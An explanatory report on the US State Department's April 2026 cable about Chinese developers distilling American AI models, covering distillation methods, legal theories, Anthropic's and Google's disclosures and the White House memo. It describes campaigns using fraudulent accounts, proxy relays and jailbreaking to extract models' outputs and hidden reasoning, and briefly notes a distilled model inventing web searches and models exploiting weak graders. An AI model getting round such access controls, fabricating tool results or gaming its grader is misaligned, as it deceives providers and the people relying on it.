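# The US State Department's April 2026 cable on distilled Chinese AI models

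## What distillation is and what a diplomatic cable does

On 24 April 2026 the US State Department sent a cable, an official message to its own staff, to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the department instructed diplomats to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American AI models with foreign governments, and that the cable mentioned the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. With the cable, a complaint that American AI companies had been making about their competitors became a subject of US diplomacy worldwide.

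Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is old and mostly uncontroversial.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A student model can learn from those probabilities.

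The classic form dates from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a Google paper about squeezing large models into small ones that cost less to run. A network that sorts images gives each possible class i a raw score z_i, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that the very small ones start to count in training. The developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at the same high temperature, then sets T back to 1 when the student is used. The small probabilities are useful because they contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a network will seldom mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it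 for a carrot.

Hinton and his co-authors tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained some information about what a 3 looks like.

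With a language model the developer does this at every position in the text. Write x for the prompt, y_t for the token at position t, and k for any token in the vocabulary. Training then minimises

L_full = −Σ_t Σ_k p_teacher(k | x, preceding tokens) · log p_student(k | x, preceding tokens)

which reaches its lowest value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Outsiders usually cannot do this with a commercial model. They reach it through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on its owner's servers, and what comes back is text. So the developer writes prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to make the remaining answers more probable:

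L_text = −Σ_t log p_student(y_t | x, preceding tokens)

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced training a student model on a teacher model's generated text as a way to shrink translation systems. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this training uses the same calculation as ordinary fine-tuning on example answers; the only difference is that another model wrote the examples.

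A made-up example shows why text can stand in for probabilities. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence about the weather with "mild" 70% of the time, "wet" 20% and "cold" 10%, while the student currently puts these at 50%, 30% and 20%. Comparing the two full lists gives a loss of 0.887. A developer with only text sees one word per answer, and the loss is 0.693 if the word is "mild", 1.204 if it is "wet" and 1.609 if it is "cold". Weighted by how often the teacher produces each word, these losses also average 0.887, so training on enough answers moves the student toward the same target as training on the full probabilities.

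One list of the teacher's next-word probabilities contains information that a student would learn only gradually from many sampled words. A student trained on samples gets no sign that "cold" is a possible next word until the teacher happens to write it. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), a small GPT-2 student that matched a larger GPT-2's probabilities reached a given level of accuracy in fewer training steps than one trained on ordinary text, and the difference was largest where the next token was most uncertain. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) adds that the losses for training on probabilities and training on samples are equivalent only on average over unlimited data, so in practice the two methods can produce different students.

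The same researchers also found, less expectedly, that a mixture of the two losses beat full probabilities alone across seven pairs of models. Sampled text is a poorer signal overall, but it pushes the student hard towards the one token that the teacher chose. This helps where a single wrong token, such as a plus for a minus in a derivation, ruins everything after it. Where "great" would do as well as "excellent", the full list of probabilities works better.

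Withholding a model's probabilities does not do much to protect it from a competent team. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the same student from the same teacher, using the student's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The student began at 15.6%. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised its score to 17.3%, and a method that used the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%. That gap overstates the value of the probabilities, because the second method also gave feedback on the student's own attempts, while the first used a fixed set of answers. A newer method that needs only text reached 45.9%. The teacher compares its own answers with the student's attempts, writes a marking scheme and grades the attempts against it.

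That method also shows how much the meaning of "distillation" has broadened. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to using a stronger model to clean training data or grade a weaker model's work.

### An example from Shanghai

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, includes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, collected outputs from OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They selected about 5,000 outputs in which the model reviewed and corrected its own work, and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese. The originals and translations together gave 10,750 question-and-answer pairs, which they used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,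 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The roughly ten thousand examples gave the 72-billion-parameter student model more training than their number suggests, because every token in an answer is a separate training target. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the set would supply over 21 million targets. The model also needed less training because it could already handle the language and most of the mathematics.

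| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions from Auto-J, rated by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions from LIMA, rated by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false premises (ChineseFactEval) | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| General facts (ChineseFactEval) | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| Safety (Flames) | 91.0 | 92.5 |
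| Safety (DiaSafety) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student was trained only on mathematics, yet it gave more thorough answers to questions about planning and programming. It got somewhat worse at factual questions, partly because it began making up web searches and their results. The planning scores come from 100 questions and three raters, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of safety examples in the training data.

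The paper is better known for a different experiment, in which the group distilled into Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. This student solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, only one more than o1-preview, and the paper's title describes this as "surpassing" OpenAI's model. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21. The student was therefore still well behind its teacher. Huang's group did warn that a distilled model cannot outperform the one it learns from.

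### Stolen weights, permitted use and open-weight models

Distillation cannot take a model wholesale, Toner (2026) told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, two days before the cable. Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Stealing a model outright means copying the file of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Toner put that file at several terabytes for a leading model. A thief who copies it gets everything the model can do without spending months on research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Somebody who distils a model gets a large set of its answers, and still needs a decent model to train, the chips to train it on and people who know how.

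Most distillation happens with everyone's consent. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. CNAS notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. Companies also tend to tolerate academics who distil for research. Some unlicensed distillation also happens between American rivals. Elon Musk testified in court in 2026 that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

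The computation is the same in all these cases, but unauthorised distillation breaks the teacher's terms of use. US officials prefer the phrase "adversarial distillation", which covers the narrower case in which the developer works for a foreign adversary or under its jurisdiction. They have in mind campaigns like the three that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, one each by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, these involved over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

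The teachers in the dispute are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their American owners mostly keep the weights, or trained parameters, secret. The three companies in the cable release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. These models aren't necessarily open-source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private. A foreign ministry, bank or university can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and nobody can recall the copy. Users can also see the model's full list of probabilities, so anyone can distil from it in the classic way.

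This is why Washington would want to talk to users as well as China. Many Western and some Asian governments have barred their officials from using DeepSeek, but its models remain among the most used on international platforms for open models, according to DZRH's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*, a longer version of the Reuters story.

### Whether distillation is illegal

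Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, which is true of the technique itself. Whether a particular case is lawful depends on how the developer got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access (Lee, 2026, *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*).

Breach of contract is the most straightforward charge. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract "the real battleground". But Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists several hurdles, including that a contract binds only those who entered into it. A developer that buys a stock of answers from a reseller may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, and a judgment against a company in China could be hard to collect.

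Copyright helps the American companies least. It protects what humans write, and according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone does not generally make an AI's output a human work. Copyright may well cover the model's own code, but distillation does not copy that code. Sokhansanj rules copyright out, and Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) finds infringement unlikely under existing US law.

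Lawyers disagree more about trade secrets. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out one theory, that everything a model has learned is a secret its owner chose to offer only through controlled access. Toner allows that recreating a rival's training data might count as acquiring a secret by improper means. But it is hard to call an answer secret when anyone with an account can get it, and Sokhansanj thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the companies have described. He would see it differently if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but he finds no evidence that they did. CNAS does cite a Google report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract a model's reasoning. If such an attempt succeeded, it could strengthen the trade-secret argument. In the European Union, trade-secret rules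 permit some reverse engineering unless a contract restricts it, according to *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, so the terms of use matter there too.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may also apply. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms alone generally does not violate the act, but using false accounts to regain access after the provider has cut you off might. The strongest legal complaint against the Chinese campaigns therefore concerns the fake identities, and American law gives much less support for calling the later training "theft".

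### How cables and demarches work

A diplomatic cable is an electronic message with a formal distribution list. The name dates from the telegraph. An office in Washington drafts the cable, other offices with a stake in the subject approve the text, and it goes out under the Secretary of State's name, whoever wrote it. A cable addressed to all diplomatic and consular posts gives every mission the same instruction and arguments at once. It binds only the department's own staff, and its force abroad depends on how each post raises the matter. An ambassador may take it to a minister, or a junior economic officer may mention it at the end of a meeting about something else.

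A demarche is a formal statement of a government's position or request, which its diplomats deliver to another government. Usually an officer asks for an appointment, goes through talking points from Washington and may leave behind a "non-paper", an unsigned page without a letterhead that neither side has to treat as an official document. The other government's official responds, often only by promising to pass the message on, and the officer reports the response to Washington in another cable. Satter reported that the department had sent its embassy in Beijing what the April cable calls a "separate demarche request" for China. The department instructed diplomats elsewhere to speak to their counterparts, but the published passages don't specify how formally.

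The replies rarely become public. Diplomats report them in internal cables, and American rules let officials classify what a foreign government tells them in confidence, because governments would otherwise say less. A host government that wants both American chips and Chinese trade also gains nothing by announcing what it told either side about DeepSeek. Public silence after a demarche is therefore normal, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the government agreed or refused.

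## The accusations before the cable, January 2025 to April 2026

The dispute became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company little known outside the field, released R1. R1 is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out the month before. Hardly any other developers had released a reasoning model at the time.

Within days Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but he did not describe it, and nobody had yet published any. OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune asked, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). The company said only that developers in China and elsewhere were "constantly" trying to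 distil leading American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to cut off accounts that tried. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

### The first congressional report

The House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the House. It said that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that the chatbot censored its answers, that the model appeared to run on restricted Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to build the model.

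The committee based its distillation charge mostly on what American companies had told it. Executives said they had "high confidence" that distillation had happened, and the committee said dozens of accounts were involved. OpenAI gave the most specific statement. It said that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning that OpenAI's models were supposed to withhold, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. It added that R1's phrasing resembled its own models' phrasing, and that DeepSeek had probably used open-source models as well. The committee offered little support for the word "unlawful" beyond OpenAI's terms of use.

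Gizmodo objected that the committee had relied on OpenAI, an interested party that had itself taken content from across the web without permission. That conduct has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. The reliance on OpenAI matters more, because others went on to cite the report as evidence. A year later, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited the committee's finding to Congress and added that "independent reporting" had corroborated it. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Of the two articles cited as corroboration, Nolan's relays Sacks's remark and OpenAI's refusal to elaborate, and the other reported that OpenAI was looking into the matter. Much of the evidence that seemed to accumulate in 2025 only repeated OpenAI's claims.

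### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek gave its own account in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of V3-Base, the general model on which it built R1. The company trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, and says it added no synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model for use in training. It concedes that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. It denies intentionally including OpenAI's output in the final phase of this training.

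If that is right, it weakens one popular piece of evidence, which is that V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood takes this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many ChatGPT answers on the web, even if nobody at DeepSeek had sent OpenAI a prompt. V3 may have picked it up this way, and DeepSeek may also have distilled.

The denial covers the base model, but OpenAI complained mainly about later stages of training, which DeepSeek describes less completely. To prepare R1, the team collected several thousand problems and had R1-Zero answer them. R1-Zero was an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, a method in which a model's attempts at problems are scored and it is trained to favour the approaches that score well. The team kept the correct, readable answers and used V3 to tidy them up. Mahmood cites the same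 paper as an admission that DeepSeek used "external data", but every model that *DeepSeek-R1* names as a source of this material is one of DeepSeek's own.

One gap is that the language model used to produce some of R1's reasoning data is unnamed. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and the model then produced more in that style. R1 also learned from a larger set of about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. The second gap is that the statement about web pages and e-books does not cover V3's fine-tuning data, which R1's non-reasoning training data drew on.

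### Three disclosures in February 2026

OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the Select Committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had traced activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. It had also seen similar behaviour from other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and occasionally from Russia. OpenAI raised concerns beyond its own losses, including DeepSeek's censorship of answers about Taiwan and the risk that a copied model would lack safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry.

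The wording grew stronger as others repeated the accusation. OpenAI, quoted in Defense One (2026), described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", which stated as fact what the committee had called highly likely. A day later FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, used OpenAI's letter to cast doubt on DeepSeek's famously low training costs. If DeepSeek had relied on better models, those costs would leave out much of what the work had required.

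Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's letter, describes the campaign of over 100,000 prompts. The prompts were aimed at the step-by-step reasoning that Gemini's users normally see only in summary, and the range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that distillers have obtained trade secrets from Google.

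Google did not say who was behind it. It blamed distillation attempts in general on private companies and researchers "all over the world", and said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. But two months later, Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese developers, and Toner told senators that all three American companies had detected attacks by Chinese firms.

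Most of the numbers in the dispute come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, and it said three Chinese companies had got round this by disguising who and where they were. It also said how many of the 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) each company had made.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says the company was after | Grounds given for naming it |
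|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning; grading of answers; politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding; using and coordinating software tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

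DeepSeek, which had worried officials in Washington for a year, accounts for less than 1% of the traffic. In some prompts, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer, which would produce worked examples for training. In others, it asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

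Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

### What 16 million exchanges could teach a model

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. Anthropic gives no dates for the campaigns, so the daily rate per account is unknown. Use per account also varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means 200 to 900, they averaged between 3,800 and 17,000 exchanges each.

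Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so any total in tokens depends on a guess about their average length. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, a figure CNAS also uses. That implies roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding sessions. At an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be only 32 billion.

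For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the fine-tuning set for R1 held 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the traffic would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. It does not hold up when each company gets its actual share:

| Company | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
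| Moonshot AI | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |

On these figures, MiniMax could have built a very large fine-tuning set, but DeepSeek could not have built one even as large as the set it had used a year earlier. However, Anthropic saw only what passed through Claude, and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

None of the three could have taught a model to read and write by this method. A model needs training data on the scale of V3-Base's to learn languages and general knowledge, and even 400 billion tokens is less than 3% of that. But a few billion well-chosen tokens can change how a capable model behaves, such as how it plans a long coding task, when it calls a search tool, and what it does if the search fails. The Shanghai group that distilled o1 had changed a large model's behavior with about ten thousand examples, but had not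 improved its grasp of facts.

Counting tokens also misses the grading. DeepSeek's published method of reinforcement learning draws several answers to the same question and gives each a score. For an answer with score r_i, the signal used in training is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a grader gives four answers 9, 7, 5 and 3 points. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the signals are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. In mathematics, a simple program can score answers by checking the final result. Essays and research plans need a judge, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the lack of a dependable one as an open problem, because a model in training learns to exploit a weak judge.

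Claude could have filled that gap with replies that contained only a grade. With four answers graded per question, 150,000 grades would cover 37,500 questions, more than half the number of general-purpose questions used in R1's reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say how many of DeepSeek's exchanges were for grading. If many were, DeepSeek's small share of the traffic may have been more useful than the token count suggests.

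DeepSeek's researchers believe that reasoning models need hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. A stronger model can help with the questions and the checking, but it can't provide the computing power.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, the data attached to requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same users. Outsiders can check almost none of this. The post contains no account records, its one sample prompt only approximates the real ones, and Anthropic does not name the other companies. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", so the US government may have seen more than the public has.

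The evidence is also better on who used Claude than on what they did with the answers. An AI company's engineers might use Claude to write software or to compare it with their own product, and 13 million coding exchanges could include a fair amount of both. Requests to grade thousands of answers against a rubric, or to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, are much harder to explain this way. The totals are somewhat uncertain too. Anthropic says distillation traffic was sometimes mixed with requests from unrelated customers, so the count depends on how well it told them apart.

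OpenAI and Anthropic also had money at stake. Chinese developers give away models that compete with the two companies' paid products, and both companies have spent billions of dollars on the assumption that customers will keep paying. Anthropic also had a policy to defend. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argued in the post that Chinese progress did not show the controls were failing, because that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The post includes no measurement of how much the progress depended on them.

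The companies making the charge had an interest in the outcome, but it could still be true, and their disclosures did not flatter them. OpenAI in effect admitted that a year of countermeasures had failed to stop the practice. Although Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, her reading is probably the most reasonable: there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but the public record does not show how much they gain by it. Later attempts to measure the gain are discussed with the cable's own warnings.

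The accused companies did little to contest the accusations. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a fuller version of the Bloomberg story. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had answered Anthropic's allegations, publicly or when journalists asked. Moonshot AI and MiniMax are not known to have replied before the cable went out. Others argued in the companies' defense that distillation is a standard technique, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) made the same argument in May. That is true, but it does not address the false accounts.

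Those accounts are central to Anthropic's allegation that the companies breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported that Anthropic had accused them of violating "corporate law".

### The April 2026 report and hearing

The House Select Committee on China published its second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on 16 April 2026, exactly a year after the first. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* lists as a finding that China "extracts frontier capabilities from American AI developers through industrial-scale fraud", whereas the first report treated distillation as something that had very probably happened. "Fraud" is easier to defend than the earlier "unlawful" distillation, at least if Anthropic is right about the accounts.

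Distillation was still a minor part of the report. According to the other three findings, China lawfully buys large quantities of chips and chipmaking equipment, and smuggles in chips that it cannot buy lawfully. The four bills that the committee singled out for passage would restrict chips, chipmaking equipment or rented computing power, and none was written to stop people from opening Anthropic accounts under false names.

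The hearing on the same day, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", had a similar balance. House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026) begins with chip smuggling, including a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced models. House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026) records three answers, none of them a plain yes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called distillation a major issue but put access to computing power alongside it. Mahmood was more worried about the theft of model weights, which American companies could not prevent if the Chinese government attempted it. Dmitri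 Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, said that leading researchers always attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and American chips.

The witnesses disagreed more sharply in their written testimony. Mahmood argued that Chinese AI is "largely founded" on distillation, and pointed to the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which has stayed at around seven months. Mahmood reasoned that copying each new American model would produce such a steady lag, while independent invention probably would not. But reading American research or waiting for chips could also produce a steady lag, and Mahmood conceded that the effect of distillation was hard to estimate. Chan (2026) told the committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain how Chinese laboratories built world-class models. Distillation can improve a model only so much,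 and Chan cited published Chinese work on making models cheaper to run, which American researchers recognise as original.

The committee and the rest of Congress could act on the complaint without settling that argument. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on the theft of AI models, which Moolenaar had originally sponsored with others. The House Select Committee on China (2026) announced this the next day in a statement welcoming new action from the White House.

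## The White House memo and the cable of 23 and 24 April 2026

On Thursday 23 April 2026, the day after the House committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memo, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (NSTM-4). It was the first major US response to AI companies' complaints about China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The State Department sent its cable the next day, and more than half of the wording that Reuters has quoted from it closely matches the memo's.

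### The charge in the memo

Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. In the passage that Asia Times quotes, he said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaking (prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

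ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* explains how proxy access works, drawing on the congressional report of the week before. A developer sends a request to a reseller instead of the American company. The reseller's software, often built from free "relay" tools, reformats the request and sends it through one of thousands of accounts, so it looks like an ordinary customer's. Programmers had copied and adapted two of these tools about 11,000 times. Resellers also serve the public, and top listings for Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, showed 50,000 transactions. Most of those buyers presumably wanted a chatbot and not training data, but their traffic makes distillers harder to detect. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by the Associated Press in Newsday, compared picking out the distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

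Some reports overstated the charge. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said the distillers were "cracking into" American networks, but Kratsios described people who open accounts under false pretences and ask questions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", but Kratsios's phrase covers private companies as well as arms of the state, and the passages quoted in the press include no accusation that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory the three US security agencies issued in September, described the campaigns in its summary only as "likely with Chinese government awareness".

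Kratsios offered little public support for the charge. He told agencies that the government had information indicating such campaigns, and in a post on X, quoted by MeriTalk, he called that information "evidence". The tens of thousands of accounts he cited are consistent with Anthropic's figure of 24,000, so the government may have had its own sources or may have been repeating Anthropic's figure. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports penalties, concedes that the debate had until then depended on disclosures by the complaining companies. Kratsios also named none of the developers he was accusing, as Defense One pointed out, so DeepSeek and the others had no specific accusation to answer.

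### Legitimate and industrial distillation

Kratsios called distillation a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry because it yields smaller and more efficient models. He called only industrial distillation that undermines American research and development "unacceptable". The administration still held this position in July, when Kratsios again praised "legitimate AI distillation" while accusing Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

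The distinction between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is important, but the published passages leave it vague. Kratsios describes the unacceptable kind as unauthorised, surreptitious and industrial in scale, but gives no number for "industrial". MiniMax's millions of exchanges with Claude would clearly qualify. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign is a less obvious case, unless the false accounts matter more than the volume. If they do, "industrial-scale" is the wrong name for the offence.

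Kratsios was harsher about the models these campaigns produced, writing that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that developers had derived from "malicious exploitation". An open-weight model's licence normally determines whether someone may use it, and Kratsios was in effect arguing that how its developer got the training data matters too. That argument could affect American users. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had recently acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model, according to the Associated Press.

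Kratsios also warned in the memo that, as methods of detecting distillation improve, foreign developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. The warning makes some sense for future models, because a laboratory that depends on new answers from Claude will struggle if Anthropic cuts it off, but it makes less sense for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

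### Four commitments

Kratsios promised that the government would do four things, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists in order:

1. share information with American AI companies about who was distilling their models and how;
2. enable the companies to coordinate better against the campaigns;
3. work with industry on best practices for identifying distillation, limiting it and repairing the damage;
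4. "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

He presented these as part of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House had promised to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". OpenAI had also described DeepSeek as free-riding in its February letter.

The first three commitments help companies defend themselves, and only the fourth might have consequences for Chinese developers. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, still called the memo "an important move", the Washington Examiner reported.

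The promised coordination is difficult because the companies are competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. The article argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, but that companies would need to check each case and cautious lawyers would slow the process. It proposes a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like one they issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information, and then a law to make the protection last. These would give companies more assurance than an instruction from the White House science office. The Law Reform Institute, the author's organisation, had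 asked the two agencies for such guidance.

None of the four commitments mentions other governments. The day before the memo, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, had told reporters that the administration might consider export controls, tailored technology restrictions or diplomatic protests. The State Department began with diplomacy the day after the memo.

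### What Reuters published of the cable

Reuters saw the cable but did not publish it. Its wording is known only from five short quotations in Satter's report, about 110 words in all. The rest of the report's description of the cable is paraphrase.

| Subject | Words quoted from the cable | What Satter's paraphrase supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Date and recipients | None | Dated Friday (24 April); sent to diplomatic and consular posts around the world |
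| First purpose | "warn of the risks of utilizing" models distilled from proprietary US ones | None |
| Second purpose | "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government" | None |
| Instruction | "concerns over adversaries’ extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" | Diplomatic staff are to speak to their foreign counterparts about these concerns |
| China | "A separate demarche request and message has been sent to Beijing" | None |
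| Companies | None | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax |
| Performance | "do not replicate the full performance of the original system" | None |
| Safeguards | "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" | It is "the campaigns" that do this |

The passages Satter quotes from the cable don't include any company's name or the word "steal", which he uses to summarize what the department says DeepSeek and other Chinese companies are doing. The cable may therefore have directly accused each of the three companies, or only mentioned what others had alleged. The second is quite possible, since Anthropic had accused the same three in February. Just Security later wrote that diplomats were to warn about "alleged model extraction" by the three, which is a fair reading but goes beyond the quoted text.

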